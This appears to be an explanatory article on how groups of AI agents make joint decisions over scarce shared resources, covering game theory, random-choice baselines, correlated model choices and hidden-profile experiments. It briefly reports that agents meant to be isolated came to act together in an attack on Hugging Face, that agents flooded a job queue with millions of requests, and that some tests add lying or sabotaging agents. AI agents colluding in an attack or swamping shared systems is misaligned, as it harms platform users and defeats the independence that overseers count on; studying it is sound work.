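# How groups of AI agents make joint decisions when resources are scarce

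## What a joint decision by AI agents involves

A joint decision is one course of action for several agents, whether they agree on it or reach it through their separate actions. An agent is an AI system that observes a situation and takes actions towards a goal. Nowadays it is usually a language model with tools, such as access to a calendar or a queue of computing jobs. Joint decisions get harder when the agents depend on something that cannot serve them all at once. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) presents test environments built around several such cases, including researchers' agents that share an overnight computing budget, patients' agents that need urgent appointments in a full clinic calendar, and programmers' agents whose changes must all pass through one or two test machines before a release.

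An agent's user is the person it acts for. When several users want the same resource, they can send their requests to a coordinator, a single agent that decides for all of them. Alternatively, each user can have a separate agent, and these agents form a team. Each member of a team has its own context, which is the text a model has in view when it produces its next step. Members know what another member has read only if a message or a shared file passes it on. The members of a silent team cannot message each other, but they may still learn something from traces left in a shared workspace. In the clinic of Paliskara and colleagues, for example, even the silent agents could read shared patient notes.

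Some teams of agents have a single goal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains that one person may put several agents on a task because its parts have to happen at the same time, because the whole is too complex for one agent, or as insurance against one of them failing. In other teams, every agent serves a different user, and the goals only partly overlap. Two agents have a common goal if they win or lose a prize together, but only similar goals if they both want a prize that only one can win. The paper calls failures among agents with the same goal "miscoordination" and failures among agents with different goals "conflict", so a conflict need not involve any hostility.

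### The formal definition

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, give a precise definition for the case of a common goal. One of their examples is a dinner menu. One agent knows which ingredients are in the kitchen, another knows what the guests like, and the two have to settle on one list of dishes. The problem has these parts:

- *s*, the true state, which no agent sees in full (everything in the kitchen and all the guests' tastes);
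- *O₁, …, Oₙ*, one partial observation for each of the *n* agents;
- *D*, the set of possible decisions (every combination of the dishes on offer);
- *R*, a reward function, which gives each decision *d* a number *R(s, d)* that is the same for all the agents.

The agents' task is to pick the decision *d* in *D* with the highest reward *R(s, d)*. The reward depends on the true state *s*, not on what the agents believe about it, so a menu that needs a missing ingredient scores zero even if it looked sensible to the agent that proposed it.

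In the procedure that accompanies the definition, each agent starts from its own observation. During the deliberation, the agents take turns adding a message to the dialogue and putting forward a proposal. After each turn, a test determines whether the group has reached agreement. If it has, the current proposal becomes the decision. If the agents reach the turn limit without agreeing, they make no decision. Wang and colleagues deliberately do not specify the test. It can require everyone's consent or only one agent's, which makes that agent the leader. The test is therefore one form of decision rule, the procedure that turns separate opinions into one decision.

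Wang and colleagues treat the task as a single choice because nothing in the kitchen changes while the agents talk. They could have written it as a Dec-POMDP (a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process), a model in which the agents' actions alter the state they face next. But that would have wrongly emphasised changes in the kitchen, when the agents' messages only pass information between them.

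### Nine agents and one machine

For example, three research groups, A, B and C, might have three agents each. Each of the nine agents has one job to run, and all nine share a machine that can run six jobs a night.

The true state *s* contains the facts about all nine jobs, but each agent observes only its own job. A decision is a set of at most six jobs to run. There are 466 such sets, 84 of which fill the machine. Suppose each of group A's jobs is worth 3 points, each of group B's 2 points and each of group C's 1 point, and the reward is the total value of the jobs that run. The best decision runs all the jobs from A and B and earns 15 points. Running two jobs from each group looks fairer but earns 12.

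If the nine agents work for one laboratory with one goal, the 15-point plan is right, and the only difficulty is that no agent can identify it from its own job. When each agent has its own user, the problem takes the general form used in *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of test environments for agents that learn by trial and error. Each agent *i* has its own reward function, *rᵢ(s, a₁, …, a_N)*, which depends on the state and on the actions of all *N* agents. The rewards can now conflict, and the joint decision can be just the list of everyone's actions. If nine agents each decide separately whether to submit a job, they have made a joint decision about the machine, even if none of them considered the other eight.

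When agents have separate rewards, there may be no single best decision. Suppose each agent's reward is the value of its own job if it runs and zero otherwise. Under the 15-point plan, group C's users get nothing, but running one of their jobs would mean dropping someone else's. None of the 84 plans that fill the machine can be improved for one user without a loss to another. Economists say such outcomes lie on the Pareto frontier. Hammond and colleagues count an outcome as conflict when it falls short of that frontier, for example when the machine runs only four jobs because the agents got in each other's way. Requiring a plan to be on the frontier rules out waste but still leaves open which six jobs should run.

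### Capacity and renewable stocks

A shared resource's capacity is the most it can serve in one period, which for this machine is six jobs a night. An overload occurs when the agents submit more than six jobs in a night. The capacity of this kind of resource resets every period, so unused places do not carry over and an overload does not reduce the next night's capacity.

A renewable stock differs because it regrows by an amount that depends on how much is left. For example, suppose a lake holds at most 100 tonnes of fish, and the stock doubles every month up to that limit. If boats take 50 tonnes from the full lake, the remaining 50 grow back to 100. If they take 70, the remaining 30 grow back to only 60, so they can't catch 70 again the next month. Repeated overuse of such a stock is known as the tragedy of the commons. The formal definition above does not quite cover this case, because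 each decision affects how much is available later, so a model has to run over many periods.

*Reformulating the Commons*, an essay on shared resources, points out that a fishery can suffer both from congestion, when too many boats crowd the same water in one period, and from harvesting that destroys the stock. Computing resources can also have more than one limit. In one scenario from Paliskara and colleagues, four researchers' agents have jobs that would need 288 million tokens (the fragments of text that a language model processes), but the budget is 100 million for the night and the ceiling is 400,000 a minute. Agents that ran at the ceiling from the start would exhaust the budget after 250 minutes, so staying within the limit for each minute does not prevent them from exceeding the budget for the night.

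### Social dilemmas and Nash equilibrium

Hammond and colleagues mention an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can choose later. This serves the user well, but if every assistant did it, nobody could get a table. This pattern is a social dilemma, which *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980) defines as a situation in which each individual does better by taking the selfish option, no matter what the others do, yet all are worse off when everyone takes it than when nobody does.

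A payoff table for two agents shows how both conditions can hold at once. The agents share a machine that can do ten units of work a night, and each may claim half or all of its capacity. An agent that claims all of it locks out one that claims half. If both claim all of it, they keep interrupting each other and finish one unit each. The first number in each cell is agent 1's payoff and the second is agent 2's. *Quantal response equilibrium for the Prisoner's Dilemma game in Markov strategies* uses the same numbers.

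| | Agent 2 claims half | Agent 2 claims all |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 claims half** | 5, 5 | 0, 10 |
| **Agent 1 claims all** | 10, 0 | 1, 1 |

If agent 2 claims half, agent 1 gets ten units by claiming everything and five by claiming half. If agent 2 claims everything, agent 1 gets one unit by claiming everything and none by claiming half. Agent 1 therefore does better by claiming everything in either case, and the same reasoning holds for agent 2. As a result, both claim everything and get one unit each, although each would have had five if both had claimed half.

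The cell with 1, 1 is the table's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no participant can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. The cell with 5, 5 is not an equilibrium, since either agent could get ten instead of five by changing its choice. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) assumed that each participant acts independently and without communication, as agents in a silent team do. Messages alone would not remove the problem in the table, because each agent could promise to claim half and still gain by breaking the promise.

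*An Application of Evolutionary Game Theory to Social Dilemmas* uses a broader definition of a social dilemma, which covers any game with at least one Nash equilibrium that is worse for everyone than some other outcome. This includes games where cooperation is also stable once established but hard to reach. Dawes's narrower definition is more useful for shared resources because it covers only the cases in which an agent always gains by taking more.

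The nine agents face a social dilemma if overloading the machine reduces its output, but not if places are merely scarce. Suppose each agent has a new job every night, and an overloaded machine runs six jobs at random and drops the rest. If all nine submit every night, each can expect two runs in three nights. A rota that rests three agents a night gives the same result, so the agents lose nothing on average by all submitting. Now suppose an overloaded machine loses time switching between jobs and finishes only three, again at random. Each agent can then expect one run in three nights if all submit every night, but still gets two under the rota. An agent that also submits on its night off, while the others keep to the rota, has a three-in-seven chance of an extra run and can expect about 2.4 runs in three nights. Submitting on the night off improves an agent's own prospects whatever the others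 do, so this version meets Dawes's definition of a social dilemma.

A payoff table describes incentives, but behaviour may depart from them. Dawes distinguishes the payoffs in a situation from the utilities that guide a person's choice, which include altruism, social norms and conscience. He notes that people with such concerns may cooperate even where the payoffs favour selfishness. Whether a language model's choices match the payoffs also has to be tested. The task may make its user's payoff clear, but the model's choice also depends on its training and instructions.

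### Earlier work in economics and distributed AI

Researchers studied these problems long before language models could act as agents. Nash published the equilibrium idea in 1950, in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*. Dawes reviewed psychological experiments on groups of people in 1980. *Reformulating the Commons* lists computer-processing units and budget allocations alongside water and timber as common-pool resources. Researchers in distributed AI, the study of several programs that act in one environment, have worked on coordination without central control for decades. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) let agents learn by trial and error in two simple games, one about gathering fruit and one about hunting in a pack, and found that competition over shared resources could produce conflict. They also objected that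 a payoff table treats cooperation as a single act, when in life it is a way of behaving over time. Agents built on language models can discuss a plan in ordinary words, and Hammond and colleagues expect this to simplify many coordination problems, at least among agents with the same goal.

### Four ways to fail

The definition and the example suggest four things that can go wrong. First, the facts that single out the best decision may exist somewhere in the group but never reach the agent that decides. Second, a poor decision rule can turn sound individual opinions into a bad joint choice, or into no choice at all. Third, the agents may reach the turn limit or the start of the night before they have settled anything. Fourth, the agents may have rival claims, such as nine jobs competing for six places, which remain even when every agent knows everything and has enough time.

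## Choosing without communication

An agent that cannot communicate with the others has to predict what they will do. Suppose nine agents share a machine that can run six jobs a night. Each agent needs to estimate how many of the other eight will submit a job. It should submit its own if it expects five or fewer, and wait if it expects six or more, since another job would then overload the machine. This holds whether the agents work for one laboratory or nine different users, because even agents with a common goal cannot tell which three of them should wait.

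A forecast that fits the record of past nights can still be wrong if every agent makes it and acts on it. Suppose nine agents share a machine, and each can see how many jobs were submitted on recent nights. If last night's total was four and all nine expect another quiet night, they all submit jobs and the machine is crowded. The next night all nine expect a crowd, so none of them submits a job and the machine sits idle.

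The economist Brian Arthur described this problem in 1994 using El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe with live music and only 60 seats. Customers decide independently whether to go, and the evening is worth it only if the bar is not too full. As *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents* explains, any expectation that all the customers share turns out to be wrong, because if they all expect a crowd, nobody comes. Arthur's simulated customers avoided this because they used different rules for predicting attendance, and each relied on whichever of its rules was currently doing best. Average attendance settled at 60, though individual evenings could still be overcrowded or half-empty. *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models* (2013) concludes that the average settles at the number of seats only if customers hold different beliefs.

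Experiments with people have had mixed results. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) describes market-entry games, in which people decide simultaneously whether to enter a market of limited capacity. The total number of entrants came close to capacity, although individual choices were hard to predict. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) cites an experiment on congestion in which people's choices swung back and forth, often to extremes, and rarely reached an equilibrium.

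### Independent and copied coin flips

Agents can avoid self-defeating forecasts by choosing at random. If each of the nine submits with probability 2/3, the average demand is 9 × 2/3 = 6 jobs, which matches the capacity. The number of jobs on a particular night follows a binomial distribution, and an overload means seven, eight or nine jobs:

P(7) + P(8) + P(9) = 0.234 + 0.117 + 0.026 = 0.377

The machine is therefore overloaded on about 38% of nights. It gets exactly six jobs on 27% of nights and fewer than six on the other 35%. If the machine still runs six jobs when overloaded and drops the rest, it completes about 5.5 jobs a night on average, compared with six under a rota.

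Now suppose that the agents run on the same model, read the same record and always reach the same answer. Each agent still submits on two nights in three, and average demand is still six. But either all nine agents submit or none do, so the machine is overloaded on 67% of nights and idle on the rest. It completes only four jobs a night on average.

The two cases have the same average demand but a different variance, which measures how widely demand spreads around the average. For *n* agents that each submit with probability *p*, independent choices give a variance of *np*(1 − *p*), which is 9 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 2. Copied choices give *n*²*p*(1 − *p*), or 18. Mori and Johnson derive a formula that covers everything in between:

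Variance = *np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

Here *ρ* is the correlation between any two agents' choices. It is 0 when they choose independently and 1 when they all copy the same coin flip. With nine agents, a correlation of 0.25 triples the variance from 2 to 6.

When capacity is very small, correlation between agents' choices can make overloads rarer but larger. Suppose the machine could run only two jobs and each of the nine agents submitted one with probability 2/9. Independent agents would overload it on 32% of nights. Agents that all copied one coin flip would overload it on only 22%, but with nine jobs each time. Mori and Johnson's argument that a higher variance directly increases the risk of overload therefore holds for a machine that runs six jobs, but not for every capacity.

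The right probability also depends on how harmful an overload is. If each of the nine agents submits with probability 1/2 instead of 2/3, overloads fall from 38% to 9% of nights, but the machine completes only about 4.4 jobs a night. An agent can use the 2/3 rule only if it knows both the capacity and the number of agents, a condition that matters a great deal in the experiments below.

### When agents have to match

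Copying is a problem for the nine agents because they have to spread out, but other tasks require it. For example, two agents with a common goal might have to save their results under the same file name or go to the same meeting place. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people often manage this by choosing a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone for reasons unrelated to the payoffs.

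*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) illustrates focal points with a game in which two players each pick a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if the numbers match. Players who choose at random match 1% of the time, but people often choose 1, 50 or 100, so they match far more often.

Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 language models the questions from an earlier experiment with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. There were 14 questions for each city, and the instructions were to pick an answer, to guess what another participant would pick, or to coordinate with that participant. The researchers measured coordination as the probability that two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer. For example, if six of nine agents chose 1 and three chose 50, this probability would be one half.

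The main comparison covered seven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). When told to pick, the models matched each other more often than people did. Their lead narrowed under the other two instructions, and people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions. The people drew on shared culture, while the models tended to favour options that were central in the list or in the structure of the question. Asking the models for the most culturally relevant option raised their coordination to the human level or above.

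Models from the same family also matched each other more often. More reasoning did not reliably help models match, and sometimes made them match less often. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate argument and then fell back on an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first option. Aharon and colleagues shuffled the options between runs, so two copies of the model that both took the first option could give different answers.

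### When agents have to differ

Being alike is a disadvantage when agents must make different choices. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) gives a minimal example with two robots and two charging bays, one on the left and one on the right. Each bay can serve one robot at a time. If the robots are identical and start from the same place, any reasoning that sends one left also sends the other left. Better reasoning does not solve this problem if both robots still reason in the same way.

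*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models in games that rewarded identical choices and games that rewarded different ones. Two copies of a model played a single round without messages, and each copy knew that the other ran on the same model. A score of 0 meant the payoff at a Nash equilibrium of the game, +1 the best joint outcome and −1 the worst. Open-weight models generally scored above 0 in two-player games that rewarded identical choices, but several of them scored below −0.5 in games that rewarded different choices.

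The two commercial models in the test, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did much better. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 when the copies had to differ. Two copies with identical input should not be able to do this. If each copy chooses the first of two actions with probability *x*, they differ with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*), which is never more than one half, so something must have distinguished the copies. Sinishaw and colleagues ran them as Players 1 and 2, which could have been enough, although in discussing the results they assume that the copies had no player number to go by. The high scores are therefore better evidence that strong models can use a small difference in their inputs to choose different actions than that they can do so without one.

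Larger groups did worse. In games between two teams of two or three agents each, most of the 11 open-weight models scored below the equilibrium when they had to avoid congestion, even with only two possible actions. With three actions, none had a positive score for congestion. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two commercial models out of the team games because of cost, so these results do not show how the strongest models would behave in a group of nine.

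Labels help agents coordinate only if the agents act on them. *Theory of Scene* (2026) presents a test in which two agents choose among eight balls within ten steps. They have to pick different balls in the competitive version and the same ball in the cooperative version. When the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of their output, was set to zero, agents with identical prompts completed no competitive episodes. Telling one agent it was the leader and the other it was the follower did not help. A higher temperature made the agents' choices differ on some steps but made them worse at the cooperative version.

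Agents that first predicted each other's choice did better in the competitive version, because even an imperfect prediction could lead them to different balls. In the cooperative version, prediction worked when one ball stood out. When several stood out equally, the agents made different guesses and failed to meet. The simplest solution for the nine agents would be to number them and agree which numbers rest each night, but somebody has to arrange that before they lose contact.

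### Johnson's experiment with seven small models

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studies the spreading problem over many rounds. In each round, seven agents decided whether to use a resource with a capacity *C* between 1 and 6. The full capacity was available again each round. When demand stayed within capacity, each agent that used the resource gained a point and each that held back lost one. When demand exceeded capacity, each agent that used the resource lost a point and each that held back gained one.

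Each agent consisted of a small language model and an adjustable number, its disposition. In each round, the model received a list of recent demand figures, such as "3,1,2,4,", and gave a probability for each possible next digit. A separate program, which knew the capacity, added up the probabilities of the digits from 0 to *C*. The sum, written *f* here, was the model's forecast of the chance that demand would fit. The disposition *d* then turned the forecast into a probability of using the resource:

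Access probability = *d* × *f* + (1 − *d*) × (1 − *f*)

Suppose the forecast gives a 30% chance that demand will fit. An agent with a disposition of 1 follows the forecast and tries to use the resource with probability 0.3. An agent with a disposition of 0 does the opposite and tries with probability 0.7. At a disposition of 0.5, the forecast has no effect and the agent tries with probability 0.5. In the runs that combined different models with changing dispositions, the initial dispositions were evenly spaced from 0 to 1.

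Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

| Level | Models | How the agents choose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical | A fixed access probability of *C*/7 |
| 2 | Identical | Dispositions that change with experience |
| 3 | Different | Every agent follows its own model's forecast |
| 4 | Different | Dispositions that change with experience |
| 5 | Different | As in level 4, but agents also form "tribes" with others of similar disposition |

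He calculated the results for levels 1 and 2 mathematically. For levels 3 to 5 he ran 20 simulations of 500 rounds at each capacity and discarded the first 50 rounds.

At capacities of 1 to 3, level 1 had the fewest overloads and level 2 the most. At a capacity of 1, the level 5 agents overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds. From a capacity of 4 upwards, levels 4 and 5 did best, and their overloads fell to nearly zero when capacity was plentiful. The curves crossed where capacity was about half the number of agents, and a crossover appeared near the same ratio with 11 and 15 agents. Johnson concludes that sophistication does harm when resources are scarce and helps when they are abundant. He advises that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations run identical, cheap software in all the cars.

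The effect of tribes depended on capacity. The seven agents usually split into two opposing tribes of three and one agent on its own. At a capacity of 2, adding tribes lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points compared with level 4, but when capacity was abundant it generally raised the rate. Johnson explains this by whether the tribes fit within the capacity. The nine-agent example shows the same effect if each of the three research groups flips one coin for its three agents, still with a probability of 2/3. Demand then exceeds six only if all three groups submit, which happens on 30% of nights, less often than with nine independent agents. But if the machine could run only five jobs, any two groups would overload it, and overloads would occur on 74% of nights.

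### Does more intelligence make overloads worse?

The main result depends heavily on the baseline. Level 1 agents use the ratio of capacity to population as their access probability, so the designer has already given them a good solution. Agents at the other levels never learn either number, and capacity affects them only through the program that processes their forecasts.

A fair coin is a more appropriate baseline for uninformed agents than the level 1 coin, which is weighted to match the capacity. The table gives the overload rate for seven agents that choose independently, first with the weighted coin and then with the fair one.

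| Capacity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coin weighted to *C*/7** | 26% | 32% | 35% | 36% | 36% | 34% |
| **Fair coin** | 94% | 77% | 50% | 23% | 6% | 1% |

The two rows cross between capacities of 3 and 4, around half the population, as Johnson's curves do. At a capacity of 1, the fair coin produces slightly more overloads than the level 5 agents did. This pattern arises without a language model, learning or tribes, because about half of the agents ask for the resource regardless of how much there is.

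The design of levels 4 and 5 pushes demand towards the same point. The initial dispositions average 0.5, so if all the models made the same forecast, the seven access probabilities would add up to 3.5 whatever the forecast was. The dispositions change later, but Johnson notes that under abundance an average of around three or four level 5 agents still used the resource. What the agents know about the capacity can therefore explain much of the crossover, without reference to their intelligence. Johnson stresses that the ratio is knowable before deployment, so a designer could give it to sophisticated agents as well.

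His finding that some agents "profit" while the system fails also needs careful interpretation. Holding back during an overload counts as a win, and it is the only way to win in an overloaded round. At a capacity of 1, agents with high dispositions won in 84.2% of rounds, but only 8.5% of rounds had no overload. These agents must therefore have won in at least 75% of all rounds by staying away from the resource, which for a car means not being charged.

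Two further features of the experiment limit how far its results generalise. First, the models have only 124 million to 410 million parameters and only predict the next number, so the results are weak evidence about agents that can read instructions and reason about a task. Johnson defends the size as realistic for devices that must run a model offline. Second, the tribes come from separate code with rules about loyalty and defection, and he acknowledges that agents might not develop such groups without it.

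### Larger models in the same kind of game

Johnson cites his work with Mori, which used large commercial models, to show that model size does not explain his results. Mori and Johnson ran 43 experiments with three or four agents sharing a resource with a capacity of 1 or 2. The agents received a written description of the game, including the capacity and the number of players, and saw the attendance in recent rounds. With four agents and a capacity of 2, large models such as GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models from the same companies overloaded it in 53.8%. Four independent agents that each made a request with probability 1/2 would overload it in 31.25%.

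The random baseline is again hard to beat, because it serves a different goal from the one the agents were given. The agents were told to maximise their own points, under the same scoring rule as in Johnson's experiment. If four such agents chose independently, they would reach equilibrium when each requested the resource about 65% of the time, since requesting and waiting would then be equally likely to win. At that equilibrium, about 57% of rounds end in overload. The small models' overload rate was therefore close to what self-interested play would produce, and only the large models' rate was well above it.

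The gap of 19 percentage points between large and small models may have another cause. Mori and Johnson varied several things at once, including the personality descriptions in the agents' prompts, and they report no significance tests for the comparison. In runs with three large-model agents and a capacity of 1, agents described as cautious overloaded the resource in 25% of rounds, while agents described as optimistic did so in 89%. A different mix of personalities could therefore explain the gap. Mori and Johnson also compared the models at a capacity of exactly half the population, where Johnson's theory predicts little difference between simple and sophisticated agents.

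Mori and Johnson compared runs that relied on the model's temperature alone with runs in which a program reversed each agent's choice 15% of the time, and found that reversing choices kept the decisions more varied. They suggest adding randomness to the final decision by having a language model set the probability of a request and a random number generator make each choice. Communication may also help, but it may not fully solve the problem. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), agents could message each other, but according to Mori and Johnson, attendance still fluctuated slightly above capacity.

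### Sameness in more realistic tasks

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes similar behaviour in agents with much more freedom. In one experiment, 30 agents built on the same model started work on a computer game at the same time. Each could create a branch, a separate line of work in a shared code repository, and give it any name. Eighteen of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", so two agents drawn at random would have agreed at least 35% of the time. That would have been a success if the agents had been looking for a focal point, but they needed separate branches, so their names collided.

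In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests. The programs kept repeating their requests, so this ratio doesn't measure how many jobs failed. A step that is sensible for one agent can quickly flood a queue when all of them take it. Ten such programs would send 2.4 million requests in a little over two hours.

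These examples are striking, but they do not show how often such failures happen. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all run on its models. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation. This also matters for votes, because agents with correlated errors can all back the same wrong answer. Designers also cannot always assume that separate agents will choose independently. According to an analysis by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, reported by Infobae, agents that were meant to be isolated came to act together in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

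## Sharing information through discussion

If the nine agents with jobs for one machine can exchange messages, they no longer have to guess who will submit. They can list their jobs, compare how much each job is worth and agree on which six to submit. But this works only if the important facts come up in the discussion and the agents act on them. In the experiments below, the members of a team share one goal, so an honest agent has no reason to hide anything. Some tests add an agent that lies or tries to sabotage the team.

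### A deliberation protocol step by step

In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, agents spoke in a fixed order until they agreed, for at most six rounds. In the simplest task, the dinner menu, each of the two agents goes through these steps:

1. It receives a private observation, which covers roughly half of the ingredients in the kitchen and one guest's rating of every dish.
2. At its turn, it reads the dialogue so far and estimates the full stock of ingredients and both guests' ratings.
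3. From this estimate it drafts a proposal, which is a menu with reasons.
4. It looks at the other agent's latest proposal and accepts or rejects it.
5. If it rejects the proposal, it writes a message. A program cuts off any message that exceeds a character limit, so the agent has to choose what to pass on.

An agent can misjudge the stock in step 2, accept an impossible menu in step 4, or leave out a crucial ingredient in step 5. In another task, three agents divide ten tasks among themselves, and only the leader can end the discussion with a decision.

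### Who hears whom

In all-to-all talk, the agents speak in turn and everyone reads every message. With nine agents, the last speaker in the first round has read eight messages and the first speaker has read none, so an early mistake can influence everything that follows. Broadcast avoids this at the start because all the agents publish their reports at the same time, before reading any others. In a third arrangement, the agents report to a manager, which decides. One round of all-to-all talk or broadcast among nine agents takes 72 readings (nine messages with eight readers each), compared with nine if they all report to a manager. However, with a manager, the decision depends on how well one agent combines the reports.

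*Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026), from Harvard and NTT Research, compares several of these arrangements. A team of agents has to identify which of 28 countries a hidden flag belongs to, but each agent sees only a crop covering one-sixteenth of the flag. A red and white crop might fit several countries, while a more distinctive one might be enough to identify the flag. The agents either broadcast messages to the whole team, report to a manager that sees no part of the flag, or talk in pairs. In pairwise talk, one randomly chosen agent at a time sends a message to another, and each agent remembers only the last eight messages it received.

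In teams of eight, no arrangement was best for every model. Teams of GPT-4o agents did better than teams of GPT-5.4 agents in pairwise talk, but worse in broadcast. In teams with a manager, the manager's model mattered most. With the same agents reporting to them, GPT-5.4 managers identified 57% of the flags and GPT-4o managers about 48%. The comparison covered 60 trials, so part of this gap could be due to chance.

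The order of messages also mattered. In one game, eight agents talked in pairs about the German flag, and three of them had the same unhelpful crop of it. Pavlova and Tanaka replayed the game with the same speakers and listeners in the same order, each time giving a clear crop to a different agent. The team's final accuracy rose by 75 percentage points when agent 4 received the clear crop, by 50 when agent 0 did and by 13 when agent 3 did. Agent 4's information could reach the rest of the team soonest, either directly or through others. But information from agents 0 and 3 was about equally slow to spread, so the difference between their results suggests that chance played a large part in these single games.

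### Hidden profiles

Agents may fail to bring up the decisive facts even when they can all hear each other. In a hidden profile, the facts everyone knows favour a wrong option, and the group can identify the right one only by pooling the facts that members hold privately. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) studied this problem with groups of people discussing candidates in a simulated political caucus.

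Suppose a laboratory's three agents have to choose one of two machines to rent, and every advantage counts equally. Machine B has three advantages, and all the agents know them. Machine A has four. All the agents know one of these, and each agent also knows one that the others do not. Each agent therefore counts three advantages for B and two for A, so all three prefer B, although A has more advantages.

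The table shows what happens as the agents reveal their private facts. In each pair, the first number is how many advantages of A an agent knows, and the second is how many advantages of B it knows.

| Private facts revealed | Agents that revealed theirs | Agents that kept theirs back |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2 to 3 |
| One | 2 to 3 | 3 to 3 |
| Two | 3 to 3 | 4 to 3 |
| Three | 4 to 3 | – |

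An agent that reveals its fact informs the others but learns nothing itself. After two agents have revealed their facts, only the third, which has not yet revealed its own, knows enough to prefer A. All three agents prefer A only once all three private facts have been shared.

Shared facts are more likely to come up because more agents can mention them. If each agent mentions any fact it knows with probability 0.8, the chance that at least one of the three mentions a particular shared fact is 1 − 0.2³, or 99%. The chance that all three private facts come up is 0.8³, or 51%. Stasser and Titus also proposed a second bias, that group members tend to bring up information that supports the option they already prefer. In the example, the agents would talk more about the advantages of B.

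Open Textbooks for Hong Kong describes an experiment in which groups chose between two candidates, with the facts distributed as in the machine example. When every member had all the facts, the groups chose the better candidate 83% of the time, so the choice was not especially hard. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three people to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about shared facts than unshared ones, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

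### Hidden profiles with language models

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, adapted the hidden profile to language models. They compared a team whose members held different facts with a single agent that held all of them. The single agent could solve each task, so a team's failure suggested a problem with the discussion rather than the difficulty of the reasoning. According to *Consilience* (2026), a paper on how agents can pool dispersed evidence, the 2025 benchmark has 65 tasks, and teams built on 15 models often settled on a wrong answer even though their members together had enough information to find the right one. Larger models and models with better general reasoning were not reliably better at pooling information.

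Anthropic found a much larger difference between models in a similar test. Four agents discussed two options, for example in hiring, investment or buying property, and then voted. Anthropic ran the test 400 times with each model. A majority voted for the right option in about 85% of runs with teams of Mythos 5 agents, compared with 17% to 36% for teams built on the other models. A single agent with all the facts chose the right option nearly every time.

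As a baseline for the low scores, four agents that each voted by coin flip would give the right option at least three votes in 5/16 of runs, or 31%, and would tie in another 37.5%. If a tie counted as a failure, most of the lower range is no better than random voting, and a model that scored 17% did clearly worse. This is the expected result if the shared facts pulled the agents towards the wrong option and the discussion did little to correct them.

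Anthropic concludes that performance improves with a model's intelligence, whereas the earlier benchmark showed no reliable link. The results may be compatible, since most of the improvement in Anthropic's test came from one model, Mythos 5. Its agents may have volunteered private facts sooner, or been more willing to change their minds when they heard one, but the share of correct votes does not distinguish between these explanations.

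Other experimental designs can separate them. In *CollabSim* (2026), a set of controlled tests of collaboration between agents, each agent votes independently before and after the discussion, so researchers can see which opinions changed. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) uses a more detailed method. In every round, each agent records a private answer, publishes an answer to the group, and decides whether to release one of its own documents. An agent that privately has the right answer but publishes the group's wrong one is conforming. If the group is wrong because a crucial document was never released, the agents failed to share information. If every agent has read the document and the group is still wrong, they failed to use it.

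### Teams compared with one agent that has all the facts

Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison on tasks that also require calculation. They tested seven models on 180 tasks, 60 each of three kinds. In the first, the agents planned menus from numerical ratings. In the second, they had to infer the guests' tastes from partial descriptions in words. In the third, they divided up jobs that drew on limited resources, such as working hours and a shared budget. The best possible decision scored 100, and any decision that broke a constraint scored zero. In the centralised comparison, a single agent received everything the team members had observed and decided in one step. In some runs, the agents could also use a calculator and a solver, a program that finds the best plan for the resources an agent enters.

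| Model and task | Team's score | Team's valid decisions | Single agent's score | Single agent's valid decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, menus with ratings, no tools | 96 | 100% | 97 | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, menus described in words, no tools | 56 | 60% | 91 | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, task allocation, no tools | 80 | 98% | 92 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B, task allocation, with tools | 60 | 92% | 36 | 40% |

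An invalid decision scores zero, so dividing a score by the share of valid decisions gives the average for the valid ones. On menus described in words, the GPT-5.1 team's valid menus averaged 93, slightly more than the single agent's 91, so the team scored lower overall only because more of its menus were invalid. Many of these invalid menus were close to workable, since the team's score rose from 56 to 80 when Wang and colleagues gave partial credit for the feasible parts.

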